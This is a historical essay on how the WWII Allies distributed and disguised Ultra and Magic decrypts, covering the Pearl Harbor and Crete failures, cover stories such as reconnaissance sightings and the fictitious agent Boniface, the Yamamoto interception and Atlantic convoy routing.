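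The 1951 study in NSA's files quotes a visitor to the 15th Army Group in Italy who counted about 16 recipients. More than half were intelligence officers. The others included the commander, General Harold Alexander, and his chief of staff, and very few of them ever saw an original message. Their clearance let them stay in Alexander's nine o'clock meeting after everyone else had left. This was reasonable, since Alexander relied on his intelligence chief to interpret the material, but it suggests that clearance could become a mark of rank as well as a response to need. At the Fifth Army, which was under Alexander's command, even the head of operations was not cleared.

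Officers below army level sometimes resented being denied Ultra. In the Pacific, XXIV Corps was responsible for almost all the fighting in one campaign for about three weeks. Its intelligence staff insisted on seeing all the Ultra themselves, because orders based on it were vaguer than the original messages. Telling too few people had far worse consequences elsewhere, above all at Pearl Harbor and in Crete.

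The arrangements were also conspicuous. Staff at a headquarters could see the locked room and the generals who went into it every morning, even if they did not know what was inside. The representatives had cover titles such as "Russian Liaison", but colleagues still wondered what they did, and at several commands jealousy and hard feelings hampered their work. At the Sixth Army Group, a representative suspected that a French liaison officer, whom the rules barred from knowing, had worked out the secret but was too polite to ask about it. The reviewers thought that intelligence chiefs should have told their staff openly that special intelligence was arriving and that speculation was forbidden. Admitting that a secret existed in order to protect its contents would have been reasonable at a headquarters where most people had already noticed.

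The 1951 study concludes that the later regulations were sound, protected the source adequately and allowed the fullest use of it. Its evidence came mostly from the people who had run the system. The Germans kept using Enigma, which makes a disastrous leak by a recipient unlikely, but their confidence in the machine could also have led them to dismiss a smaller leak. The Allies' success in keeping the secret therefore cannot show how much the recipient lists contributed to it.

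The representatives judged that "substantial security was rather easily attained" but that perfect security was impossible. They had no serious trouble guarding the documents. Their hardest task was to stop recipients from acting on Ultra without cover. A commander was responsible for winning or losing his battle, and the review in NSA's records describes the temptation to misuse Ultra as at times "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders and periodic directives from above proved somewhat inadequate. One representative reduced the regulations to five rules and put them on a poster in his Ultra room. The representatives could strike a careless sentence from a written summary, but they could not check every order a general gave or every conversation he had about the next attack.

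## When too few people know: Pearl Harbor and Crete

Rules that stop commanders from misusing a secret can also stop them from using it at all. The person who could act on a decrypt may never see it, may see it without enough background to understand it, or may have orders not to act on it. During the fighting in Norway and France in 1940, for example, Bletchley read a large volume of Enigma traffic, but Hinsley says commanders could make no practical use of it because the British lacked the secure procedures and expertise to pass it on.

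Axelrod and Iliev's model does not include this failure. In the model, the holder of a secret advantage sometimes gives up a gain to protect the secret, but always knows how large the gain is. Before Pearl Harbor, the officials who held the decrypts did not know how the commanders in Hawaii, who were unaware of what was being withheld, would have interpreted them.

### Who saw Magic in 1941

American codebreakers were decrypting a few hundred Japanese diplomatic messages a week. Intelligence officers usually chose no more than 25 a day to show senior officials. According to HistoryNet, an official normally saw only the translation, without analysis or notes, and could not keep a copy. To compare a message with one from the previous week, he had to rely on memory.

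According to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994), the navy's readers of the translations were Secretary Frank Knox, Admiral Harold Stark (the Chief of Naval Operations), Stark's deputy, the heads of naval intelligence and war plans, and the president's naval aide. The army supplied translations to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General Marshall, its own war plans chief and Secretary of State Cordell Hull. In January 1941 the two services agreed on a chart that accounted for every copy of a translation, according to *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (Benson, 1997). Stimson had closed the earlier American codebreaking bureau in 1929, when he was secretary of state, and in 1940 the White House told the army's chief signal officer not to inform him that the work had resumed.

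On the evening of 6 December 1941, a naval lieutenant brought President Franklin Roosevelt a locked pouch containing the first 13 parts of Japan's 14-part reply in the negotiations with Washington. According to Time, Roosevelt read them in ten minutes, waited while his adviser Harry Hopkins read them, and then said, "This means war." Nobody made sure that Marshall and Stark saw the same pages that night, and secrecy does not excuse the delay, because both men were entitled to see them.

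### What Washington sent to Hawaii

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the army forces assigned to protect it. Neither could decode Japanese diplomatic messages locally. Washington sent Kimmel the gist of some decrypts in the first half of 1941, but Parker concludes that it sent him nothing directly from Magic after July. No rule in either service prohibited sending it, but officials wanted to protect the source and keep the evaluation of diplomatic material in Washington.

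*Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?*, a chapter in the National Security Agency's *Certain Aspects of MAGIC in the Cryptological Background*, adds that thousands of Japanese nationals lived on Oahu and that officials assumed some of them were spies. General Sherman Miles, the army's intelligence chief, also thought that sending even gists of the decrypts would overload the radio circuits and endanger the secret. He considered the navy's ciphers safer than the army's, but not safe enough to remove the danger. The chapter points out that the navy was using a machine invented by army personnel, and argues that either service's ciphers could have carried all the important decrypts safely. If so, Washington withheld the decrypts partly because Miles misunderstood how secure American ciphers were.

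The secrecy also made it harder to notice who had been left out. Stark and Admiral Richmond Turner, his war plans chief, both testified that they had thought Kimmel was receiving Magic. Neither checked during more than six months of worsening relations with Japan. Miles believed the navy would share what it had with Short.

Washington did warn Kimmel and Short, in messages on 24, 27 and 29 November that drew partly on the decrypts. The first two named the Philippines among the likely targets. Kimmel's own radio intelligence unit reported to him daily on Japanese ship movements. But he depended mainly on what Stark chose to tell him about the state of relations with Japan, according to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a later naval inquiry.

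Secrecy then limited who in Hawaii received the warnings. Washington had told Short to limit the message of 27 November to the "minimum essential officers", and he interpreted this so narrowly that some officers who needed the warning never received it. Kimmel failed to ensure that the admiral responsible for the navy's patrol planes knew of it. Another admiral took a task force to sea without having heard any of the warnings.

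### The Joint Committee's findings

The Joint Congressional Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) published its report in July 1946, after hearings that had made Magic public. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, quotes the committee's findings on intelligence at length. The committee praised the codebreakers and accepted that their work had to stay confidential. But it objected that Washington had treated the breaking of the codes as "of more importance than the information obtained from decoded traffic", a premise it called "rather specious".

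General Hayes Kroner, who ran the intelligence branch of the army's intelligence division, was never allowed to see Magic, although his subordinate, Colonel Rufus Bratton, delivered it around Washington. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the information it wanted from espionage in the United States, but nobody told the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies.

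There was a reasonable case for being careful with the FBI. According to Benson, the trials of a German spy ring that the bureau arrested in July 1941 exposed information about American codebreaking. But the FBI could have used Tokyo's list without knowing where it came from, and the committee thought that paraphrasing would generally have protected the source. It added that senior officials deserved at least as much trust as the many clerks and translators who handled Magic every day. This comparison is a little unfair, because officials, unlike translators, might give the secret away by acting on what they read.

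The committee thought Washington's decision to withhold the full decrypts from Hawaii was reasonable, but said Kimmel and Short should have received the relevant parts as estimates. It still assigned their commands the "ultimate and direct responsibility" for failing to meet the attack, because they already had a good deal of evidence. The table lists the main items from the Central Intelligence Group's study.

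| Evidence | Who had it before the attack | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's requests for regular reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor | Intelligence officers in Washington | They did not consider what the requests might mean, and sent nothing to Hawaii |
| Tokyo's orders to its diplomats to destroy their codes | Washington and Kimmel | Kimmel did not think they meant immediate war, and did not tell Short |
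| The disappearance of four Japanese aircraft carriers from radio traffic | Kimmel | He accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters |
| A telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft, searchlights and ships | Short, on the evening of 6 December | He and his intelligence chief saw nothing to get excited about |
| A decrypt suggesting that Japan might act at 1 p.m. Washington time on 7 December | Washington | Officers were slow to see its importance, and nobody told Marshall that the army radio could not reach Hawaii |
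| A radar contact more than 130 miles from Oahu | The army in Hawaii | Nobody acted on it |

The requests about ships were the only messages that secrecy clearly kept from Hawaii, and officers in Washington had read even those for weeks without seeing their significance. Washington did tell Kimmel about the orders to destroy codes. Nearly every expert witness said that these orders meant war, but Kimmel told the committee that he had not thought them "of any vital importance". Short said they would have affected him more than anything else. Washington had assumed that Kimmel would draw the obvious conclusion, so it sent him the fact without its own interpretation. The committee recommended sending both in future.

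Both commanders testified that Magic would have completely changed their view. The committee thought this doubtful, given how the commanders had treated the evidence they did have. Its doubt seems fair given how Kimmel treated the missing carriers, but the requests about ships might have worried him more than they worried Washington, because he had one main anchorage to protect while Washington was watching the whole Pacific.

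### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave a different explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that Washington had enough relevant information but struggled to pick out the signals, the clues to what Japan was about to do, from the noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence. The messages that mattered were easy to identify after the attack, but before it they had fitted several other possible Japanese moves at least as well.

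The diplomatic decrypts support her. No decrypt read before the attack named Pearl Harbor as the target, and Parker found that the diplomatic messages contained nothing about the movements of the Japanese fleet. Tokyo asked its diplomats about ships in Hawaii, but also about American forces in Panama, in Manila and on the West Coast, and most of the evidence pointed to an attack on the Philippines.

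General Charles Willoughby, who ran intelligence for General Douglas MacArthur in the Pacific, disagreed. He swore in May 1945, when he already knew what had happened, that a competent officer who had seen the messages from 14 November onwards would have concluded "instantly" that Pearl Harbor was a target. But as *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* points out, the British had owned a Purple machine since January 1941, could also read other Japanese diplomatic systems, and depended on the American fleet to protect their interests in Asia, yet they did not predict the attack. The chapter also cites the Philippines, where the navy had a Purple machine and Japanese aircraft still caught MacArthur's planes on the ground. This is weaker evidence, because MacArthur had known for hours that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and failed to react, which no decrypt could have fixed.

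Joseph Rochefort, who led the navy's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, agreed that a Purple machine there would have made no material difference. Station HYPO (2018) quotes him as saying that historians had "unduly stressed" the matter, since Kimmel would have acted on instructions from Washington whatever he had read.

The useful details were in the Japanese navy's messages, which the Americans could not yet read. Parker blames this on how the US Navy had assigned its staff. About two-thirds of its codebreaking officers, 53 men, were in Washington, where diplomatic traffic took up much of their effort. Another twelve were in Hawaii and nine in the Philippines. Even some of the diplomatic traffic went unread, because intercepts often travelled by mail and very few people could translate Japanese. One message with questions about the fleet's defences at Pearl Harbor was still untranslated on 7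 December, so wider distribution would not have helped in that case.

Wohlstetter's argument is a strong answer to the claim that Washington already had the attack plan. But the secrecy around Magic's distribution still caused some of the failures of analysis, as well as keeping the decrypts from Hawaii. Separating signals from noise takes time, files and several people looking at the same evidence. An official who had a few minutes with a single sheet before handing it back was badly placed to do it.

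### General Freyberg and the second source

General Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealander in charge of defending Crete, did have the intelligence. Hinsley says that Bletchley had decrypted full details of the German plan in good time before parachute troops attacked the island on 20 May 1941. Freyberg still lost the airfield at Maleme. The Germans flew in reinforcements and held the island by the beginning of June.

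Freyberg's son Paul, who wrote his biography, blamed the rules protecting Ultra. He argued that General Archibald Wavell, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, had forbidden Freyberg to act on Ultra unless a second source confirmed it. By this account, Freyberg knew that Maleme was in danger but could not send more troops there. The historian Antony Beevor argued that Freyberg had worried too much about an invasion by sea and had misread the signals. On 21 May Freyberg received a signal that listed both an airborne landing and the possible arrival of some small ships. Beevor thought that Freyberg read the two as one major seaborne attack near Canea, and so held back troops he needed for a counter-attack at Maleme.

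An order to protect Ultra could explain why Freyberg did not strengthen Maleme before the battle, but it cannot explain the weak counter-attack afterwards. By then the parachutists had landed, so he needed no decrypt to justify attacking them. Beevor's account better explains what happened on 21 May.

What happened before the battle is harder to establish. The Allies issued their common written rules almost three years later, so those rules don't show what Wavell told Freyberg. The British rule about providing cover also differed slightly from requiring a second source, because a general could be certain that a decrypt was true and still need cover. If Wavell did give the order, it was too cautious. Any general who feared an airborne attack would guard his airfields, so sending another battalion to Maleme would have given the Germans little reason to suspect that Enigma had been broken.

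Secrecy may also have contributed to the misreading, because if Freyberg could not discuss the signals with his staff, nobody could correct him. Ultra was still useful, whatever restrictions he was under. Hinsley credits it with turning the German success into a "Pyrrhic victory", one in which the winner's losses are too heavy.

### The lawyers of the Special Branch

After Pearl Harbor, Stimson wondered whether the army had made full use of Magic. On the last day of 1941 he discussed it with his adviser John McCloy, a New York lawyer, who recommended Alfred McCormack, a former partner from his firm. According to HistoryNet, McCormack spent his first two months in Washington reading old decrypts and studying how the army handled them. He found that the intelligence officers took whatever the codebreakers sent them and never told them what to look for. He also thought it foolish to give busy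 officials raw messages. The "real job", he wrote, was to "dig into the material", compare it with outside information and bring out what did not appear on the surface.

In May 1942 McCormack's small section became the Special Branch of army intelligence. Colonel Carter Clarke, a regular officer who knew how to deal with the army's bureaucracy, was its chief, and McCormack was nominally his deputy. Over the next year and a half the branch grew to about 100 officers and 300 civilians. One officer estimated that 85% of his colleagues were lawyers and the rest academics. McCormack believed that young lawyers, trained to search masses of documents for a case, were better suited to this work than any other group.

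On most days the branch produced a "Magic Summary" of about ten pages. Clerks cross-referenced each important message with earlier ones, and officers noted whether it marked a change. The summaries went to about eleven offices in the War Department, ten in the navy and at least two in the State Department. Readers still had to return them, but the branch now recorded who had seen what, and burned every copy it did not need for its files. No such record existed before Pearl Harbor, and the Joint Committee complained that nobody could prove whether a particular official had seen a particular message.

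HistoryNet credits McCormack with much of what Magic later achieved, including its contribution to the plans for the Normandy landings. His share is hard to measure, because the army's codebreakers were also improving. The number of messages reaching the branch rose from a few hundred a week to a few thousand in 1943, so its readers would have learned more even under the old system.

The summaries were mainly for Washington and did not by themselves solve the problem of informing commanders overseas. Field commanders came to rely instead on the Special Liaison Units and their American equivalents. The army and navy had rewritten their distribution rules soon after Pearl Harbor, and by May 1943, according to NSA, these were practically identical to the British rules.

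## Cover stories: giving the enemy another explanation

Restricting who knew about Ultra protected it mainly while nobody was acting on it. When the Allies acted on it in ways the enemy could see, they protected it with cover, a believable alternative explanation for what they did.

Deception aimed instead to make the enemy expect something the Allies did not intend to do. In 1943 British officers floated a body ashore in Spain with forged letters pointing to landings in Greece. Two weeks later, according to Gilbert, the German high command ordered stronger defences at Greek ports, although the Allies were about to invade Sicily. A cover story hid only how the Allies had learned something, so much of it could be true. The reconnaissance aircraft did fly, and its crew did see the ships.

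### What the rules demanded

The Allied rules of March 1944, which the 1951 study in NSA's files reprints, name four things that might make the Germans suspect their ciphers: a captured document, an intercepted message, a prisoner's remark, or a badly considered action. A short section on using the material set these conditions:

- A commander had to camouflage any action so that it could not lead the enemy to conclude that it rested on Ultra alone.
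- He could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, unless suitable reconnaissance had also gone out.
- If he gave the job to a unit without access to Ultra, his orders could never include the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship, that had come from a decrypt.
- Pilots could hear only what they needed for the mission, and only details that the Allies might have learned in some other way.

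Under regulations of August 1945 for lower-grade signals intelligence, commanders were to send reconnaissance far enough ahead of an attack for the enemy to think the reconnaissance had prompted it.

The rules also said that "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. This is stricter than Axelrod and Iliev's rule, under which a small gain justifies a small enough risk. A flat ban suited a secret that so many commanders shared, but they could not tell from the wording whether a larger prize, such as an enemy army's fuel, justified a risk.

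Churchill had asked for something similar during the desert fighting of November 1941. In a telegram that Gilbert quotes, he told General Claude Auchinleck, Wavell's successor in the Middle East, to pass Ultra into the battle zone only as statements on his own authority, with "no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence". The second condition is harder to meet, because a long run of attacks looks too lucky even if each one has a good explanation.

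### Five methods of disguise

The 1951 study lists the Allies' methods under five headings. Most of the examples in the table come from reports by officers who handled Ultra at American headquarters.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Send reconnaissance before attacking a specific target | An air command sent a pilot to look at woods where Ultra had placed German vehicles |
| Credit another source, such as a prisoner, a sighting, or a real or invented agent | Two officers at the Sixth Army Group pieced together roughly correct stories from agents' and reconnaissance reports for the French First Army, which could not receive Ultra |
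| Credit lower-grade signals intelligence | Ninth Air Force analysts offered a "guess", ostensibly from radio traffic, that ordinary fighters were protecting the jets' airfields |
| Put conclusions without a source into widely read documents | The supreme headquarters' weekly list of bombing targets closely followed Ultra without mentioning it |
| Leave the source out of orders | American submarine captains in the Pacific received precise information mixed with slang |

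Only the first method was aimed directly at the enemy. The others mostly misled Allied officers and men who might talk, lose papers or be captured.

Misleading one's own side reduced the value of the information. A visitor to Italy described how intelligence staffs handled Ultra reports that a particular German division was moving up to the front. They could attribute the news to an air photograph or a prisoner, but only if they had one that suggested it. Otherwise they might write that German losses made reinforcement likely and list the five divisions available, knowing which one had its orders. Until lower-grade evidence arrived and they could say more, a reader without access to Ultra had to prepare for five possibilities.

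### Targets on land

The vehicles in the woods were near the German town of Marburg. According to the post-war review in NSA's records, the signal about them arrived early one morning. Two senior officers of the air command ordered one short flight over an area that included the woods, so the pilot could believe he had found the vehicles himself. This delayed the attack slightly. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers that was already nearby. By the end of the day the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks.

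In March 1945 the German commander in the west refused to give one of his army groups the whole output of two ammunition factories, explaining that they made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the western front. The Allied air forces knew of both factories but had never bombed them. Within hours of receiving the decrypted message, the US Ninth Air Force destroyed both, along with two or more similar targets nearby that it chose as cover.

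These decoys explained the choice of targets better than the timing. A suspicious German could have noticed that both factories burned soon after a signal described their importance. But Germany was about two months from surrender, so Ultra had little future value to protect, and a weaker cover story was easier to justify. Unlike a reconnaissance flight, the decoys also endangered the people who worked in the other buildings.

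Sometimes the Allies were bombing so heavily that they needed no special cover. During one period, their aircraft made daily attacks on villages about a dozen miles behind the front. If Ultra located a German division in one of these villages, an officer could add that village to the next list of targets.

Looking for a cover story could also improve the intelligence. In Normandy a captured pilot said his unit flew from near a town called Essay. An intelligence officer who had never heard of an airfield there assumed the pilot meant Lessay and recommended bombing it. The Ultra representative remembered decrypts that put German fighters at Essay and Lonrai and showed that Lessay was ploughed up. He could not mention the decrypts, but the prisoner's story gave him a reason to have the area photographed. The photographs showed the airfields at Essay and Lonrai and a third, at Barville, which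 Ultra had not mentioned. Aircraft attacked all three the next day.

### From decrypt to sunken convoy

Cover was hardest to maintain in the Mediterranean, where the British used Ultra against the same target for many months. Rommel's army in North Africa depended on supplies shipped from Italy. In June 1941 Bletchley broke the machine cipher that the Italians used for much of their shipping. From July, British commanders had advance notice of almost every convoy, according to *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea* (Stille, 1994).

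In his 1993 talk, Hinsley described what he called the standard procedure. Together with Stille's account of the naval squadron at Malta, it gives this sequence:

1. Bletchley decrypted the sailing plans and sent them to the commanders in the Mediterranean.
2. Officers at a small centre in Cairo, and later in Algiers, chose the targets. If seventeen ships were at sea and the British could not sink them all, they decided which five to attack first and which five next.
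3. They sent an aircraft or submarine to a place from which its crew would see the ships. The crew did not know why they were there.
4. The crew reported the sighting by radio, and German and Italian listeners intercepted the report.
5. Aircraft, submarines or warships attacked.
6. Bletchley read the enemy's signals about the losses.

The procedure relied on Italian signals intelligence. The British wanted the Italians to overhear the aircraft's report, because an aircraft that went unnoticed would not have explained anything. The crew's ignorance also helped, because they would send a natural message and could not reveal the truth if captured.

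One of its greatest successes came in November 1941. A convoy of seven merchant ships left Naples on the 7th, and a reconnaissance bomber from Malta found it on the afternoon of the 8th. Force K, the squadron at Malta, had two light cruisers and two destroyers. Its commander received the intelligence only as operational orders. His ships opened fire at about one o'clock the next morning, aiming by radar, and sank all seven merchant ships.

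That month Churchill saw a naval signal from Malta giving details of a convoy and worried that someone had been careless with Ultra. In a reply quoted by Gilbert, Menzies, the head of MI6, said the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts. The Italians knew only that an aircraft had seen the ships, but to someone who had already read the decrypts, good cover could look the same as a breach of the rules.

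Giving commanders orders without the intelligence behind them could be dangerous. On 19 December Force K ran into an Italian minefield and ceased to be an effective force. Stille thinks the British might have avoided this if someone had passed on the Ultra intelligence they already had about Italian minelaying, or had cleared the squadron's commander to see it.

A sighting also gave the convoy some warning. *The Sestriere convoy*, an account of one crossing in October 1942, says that the British knew the freighter Sestriere's plans two days before she sailed. They later learned her revised route and that her fouled hull had cut her speed to 12½ knots. At 6.15 a.m. on 6 October a British aircraft saw the convoy, and the Germans reported the sighting by radio. Eight Liberator bombers set out to attack at dusk. Four turned back or failed to find the ships, German fighters met the others, and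 no bomb hit. Sestriere reached Benghazi the next day with more than 1,000 tonnes of cargo. The Germans had already arranged her escort, so the twelve hours' warning may have changed little, though it could have mattered for a less well-protected ship.

### How many submarines?

Hinsley said these sightings led the Germans and Italians to believe the British had 400 submarines, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft there. If so, the cover worked very well, because the enemy attributed Ultra's successes to submarines and aircraft that Britain did not have.

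Other accounts support Hinsley on how little the British had. Stille describes few submarines at Malta at the start and a severe shortage of photographic reconnaissance aircraft throughout the theatre. Hinsley's figure of three aircraft may be right for a bad day, although Malta had a whole reconnaissance squadron by late 1941. The figure of 400 submarines is much more doubtful, because it is far more than the entire Royal Navy had and Hinsley was speaking some fifty years later without citing an Axis document. The Italians may well have overestimated the patrols, but the figure is too uncertain to show by how much.

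His claim that the British at times sank 40–60% of the ships bound for North Africa is better supported. Stille says that 16% of Axis cargo failed to arrive between June and October 1941, 62% that November, and 44% in October 1942. According to a 1992 lecture from King's College London, sinkings rose from 20% to 50% of ships sailed around the British offensive of November 1941. But these are peaks. In February and March 1942 large convoys reached Tripoli untouched, even though the British were reading their plans, because German bombing had crippled Malta. This unevenness probably helped to protect the secret, because losses rose and fell with the strength of the British forces at Malta, as they would have if ordinary patrols had been finding the ships.

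It is unclear how many of the sinkings the British owed to Ultra. Stille reports that British intelligence had tracked all but two of the 48 cargo ships sunk on the way to North Africa between June and October 1942. But he also cites an Italian historian's conservative estimate that Ultra led directly to the loss of 86 of the 565 merchant ships that Italy lost between 1940 and 1943. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, studied the two months before Rommel's last attack towards Suez. A summary of their article, *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), quotes their finding that Ultra was not always accurate or timely. If they are right, the convoy war was a less impressive success for codebreaking, but it is easier to see why the cover stories worked. Many British patrols really did find ships without Ultra's help, which made the arranged sightings harder to tell from genuine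 ones.

The British could not always provide a sighting. On 28 February 1943 a decrypt revealed that Rommel planned to attack Medenine, in Tunisia, where a single division guarded the British supply lines. General Bernard Montgomery rushed 400 tanks and a division of infantry 200 miles along the only tarmac road. Rommel attacked on 6 March, lost 52 tanks without destroying any, and called off the battle that evening. Three days later decrypts showed that the Germans were suspicious of how much the British knew. Medenine is a plausible reason, since Rommel had expected a weak position and found a prepared one, though Gilbert does not say that it caused the suspicion.

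In the Atlantic, the British mainly used Enigma decrypts to steer convoys away from U-boats. They could not use an aircraft to "discover" the reason for a detour, so for cover they relied more on radio direction-finding and rumours of miraculous radar.

### Boniface, the agent who did not exist

Boniface was the imaginary agent whom the British credited with their early decrypts. They invented him hastily in the spring of 1940, because Bletchley had begun to read Enigma regularly before anyone had arranged how to tell commanders about it. If the Germans had captured a report, they would have looked for a traitor instead of a fault in their machine. The Admiralty never used the story. In May 1941 decrypts for General Wavell in Cairo still carried the prefix OL, which looked like the label of an individual spy. Churchill sent Wavell the full text of one and added that he presumed the general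 realized the "authoritative character" of the information.

He had reason to be anxious, because many officers distrusted spies. Brigadier Tiltman's uninformed readers, who threw the reports away, acted sensibly given what the British had told them. A spy may be lying, guessing or working for the enemy, while a decrypt contains one German officer's own words to another. By attributing decrypts to spies, the British therefore hid the best reason to believe them. Attributing the information to an aircraft sighting avoided this problem, because sailors took sightings seriously.

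Historians disagree about how much damage this cover story did. Ralph Bennett, who had helped to write Bletchley's signals to commanders, argued in *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy* that for some time few recipients knew the truth, and that generals brought up to distrust agents gave the intelligence little attention. A reviewer in the London Review of Books disagrees, saying that all recipients heard a full explanation after the campaigns in Norway and France, with a few possible exceptions such as General Freyberg in Crete. The reviewer says the cover story survived mainly in London ministries, where cleared and uncleared staff worked side by side. A shortage of German army decrypts, rather than the cover story, limited Ultra in North Africa before 1942.

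The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Tiltman's sceptics were officials without clearance. The cover story probably did most of its harm to them and to any general who, perhaps like Freyberg, had to act before hearing the full explanation. Churchill was fond of the disguise and kept writing of "Boniface" until the end of the war, after the British had otherwise dropped it. He used the name in telegrams to generals who knew what it meant, so by then it served as a code word. The British told the Soviets a related story, that disloyal German officers were passing news through Switzerland.

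### The killing of Admiral Yamamoto

In April 1943 the Americans used a decrypted JN-25 message to plan an attack that was very hard to explain as luck. The message gave the itinerary for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's tour of bases in the Solomon Islands, including the date, 18 April, and the times at which he would leave Rabaul and land near Bougainville. Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. American fighters on Guadalcanal had just enough range to reach him.

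Admiral Nimitz discussed with Edwin Layton, his intelligence officer, whether killing Yamamoto was worth the risk of Japan learning that its code had been broken. Japan might also replace him with someone better, but Layton argued that it had nobody of equal standing and that Yamamoto's death would shock the whole country. Nimitz authorised Admiral William Halsey, the commander in the South Pacific, to go ahead. Accounts that President Roosevelt personally approved the mission rest on little evidence. The cover story was that Australian coastwatchers, who reported on Japanese movements from behind enemy lines, had seen Yamamoto board an aircraft at Rabaul.

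Sixteen P-38 fighters flew more than 400 miles, low over the sea and in radio silence, and met Yamamoto's two bombers and six escorts within about a minute of the planned time. The P-38s shot down both bombers and killed Yamamoto.

The coastwatcher story was obviously weak, because a man hidden near Rabaul might have reported an important passenger but could hardly have known the route and timetable early enough for fighters to be waiting so far away. No reconnaissance aircraft had flown ahead for the Japanese to see, so the attack would have broken the rules the Allies issued for Europe a year later, which required reconnaissance before an attack on a specific target.

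The Americans also kept the secret poorly. The truth, or something close to it, spread among servicemen in the South Pacific, and one pilot reportedly boasted about the target over the radio on the way home. In May a war correspondent who had interviewed some of the airmen wrote that the Americans had followed Yamamoto's movements for days. Censors stopped the article, and Halsey was furious with the men who had talked.

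Tokyo announced the admiral's death on 21 May. Some Japanese officers suspected that the Americans had read the signal, but the navy had changed part of the code in early April, and its specialists reportedly thought the new version was safe. The navy kept using JN-25, changing it periodically as usual, and the Americans continued to read much of the traffic.

The cover story did little to protect the secret, because it did not fit the facts well enough to persuade a careful investigator. The Americans kept their access to JN-25 mainly because the Japanese were confident in the code. That outcome does not show that Nimitz was right to take the risk. If the attack made the Americans even 10 percentage points more likely to lose JN-25, it was worthwhile only if Yamamoto's death was worth more than about a tenth of the intelligence they could still expect from the code, and in April 1943 the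 war against Japan had more than two years left to run.

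## Avoiding U-boats or attacking them: naval Enigma in the Atlantic

When the Allies learned from a decrypt where U-boats were waiting, they could steer a convoy around them, a practice called evasive routing, or send ships and aircraft to sink them.

When a convoy evaded the U-boats, their crews saw only empty sea. To suspect the cipher, the Germans had to notice that the U-boats were missing too many convoys and then rule out weather, bad navigation and chance. An attack on a U-boat was much easier to notice, because the boat vanished, or its crew radioed for help, at a place the Germans had mentioned only in cipher.

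Dönitz noticed one run of evasions. In early January 1943, soon after Bletchley regained access to the U-boat cipher, the Allies took some convoys off their usual routes, and the U-boats found only one convoy in two weeks. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a US Navy study from the early 1950s, quotes his war diary for 15 January. His U-boats had missed four convoys, and he assumed that the enemy had changed routes. He thought this "only to be expected", but was puzzled that the English had kept to the old routes for nearly six months.

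### How the Tracking Room moved a convoy

In London, the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room kept a chart of the Atlantic on a large table. Coloured pins marked confirmed U-boat positions, doubtful sightings and estimates. Rodger Winn, a barrister whom the navy had first taken on as a civilian volunteer, headed the room. According to HistoryNet, he called his estimates "useful fictions", and his superiors routinely approved the route changes he recommended.

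Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, describe this work from three perspectives. Patrick Beesly had been Winn's deputy, Kenneth Knowles had been Winn's American counterpart, and the historian Jürgen Rohwer had served in the German navy. Beesly explains that each U-boat's voyage produced a predictable series of signals. Escort vessels reported when it left port. The U-boat reported when it cleared the Bay of Biscay or passed Iceland, received a point to steer for, and a day or two later received orders to join a group. The Tracking Room could therefore make a fair guess at the U-boat's movements even when some messages were late.

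The Germans gave positions by lettered and numbered squares on a chart, and from November 1941 they disguised the letters as well. Working out which square an order referred to took anything from minutes to days. Dönitz kept moving his patrol lines, so a decrypt more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

Rohwer reconstructed one case from October 1941. On the 6th the U-boat command ordered several U-boats to a point south-east of Greenland, which lay exactly on the route of SC 48, a slow convoy bound from Canada to Britain. Bletchley read the order on the night of the 8th. The Admiralty recommended a more southerly course on the 9th, and the US Navy, which handled routing in the western Atlantic, sent it to the escort commander by the next morning. Further orders, which Bletchley read on the 12th, suggested that the U-boats were forming a line across the convoy's path.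 The Admiralty recommended another turn, and Washington ordered it two hours later. The new course brought SC 48 close to a westbound convoy, and a troop convoy then had to go around both.

By the 14th the Tracking Room knew exactly where the U-boats would be waiting, and SC 48 was passing to the south of them. Early the next morning U-553 met the convoy by accident while heading for a new line that the U-boat command had ordered only hours before. In three nights the U-boats sank nine ships. They also torpedoed the American destroyer Kearny, causing the first American deaths of the battle, seven weeks before Pearl Harbor. The plot was still useful after the evasion failed, because it showed no U-boats ahead of another convoy, whose five American destroyers could then leave to help SC 48.

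Evasion also depended on the escort commander following his orders. In January 1943 the Allies routed TM 1, a convoy of fuel tankers from Trinidad, south of the Azores to avoid U-boats. The escort commander went north instead because he needed calmer water to refuel his ships. Only two tankers reached port. Knowles found the detour especially galling because the commander had just come from the British office that routed convoys. ibiblio's *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, a US Navy history, adds that a U-boat bound for Trinidad had already sighted the convoy, so the detour may not have been the only cause of the losses.

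### What evasion saved in 1941

According to Hinsley, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. He cites an estimate that reading naval Enigma saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in the monthly average accounts for just under a million tons of this. The rest comes from allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea, which could have been expected to sink more ships than before.

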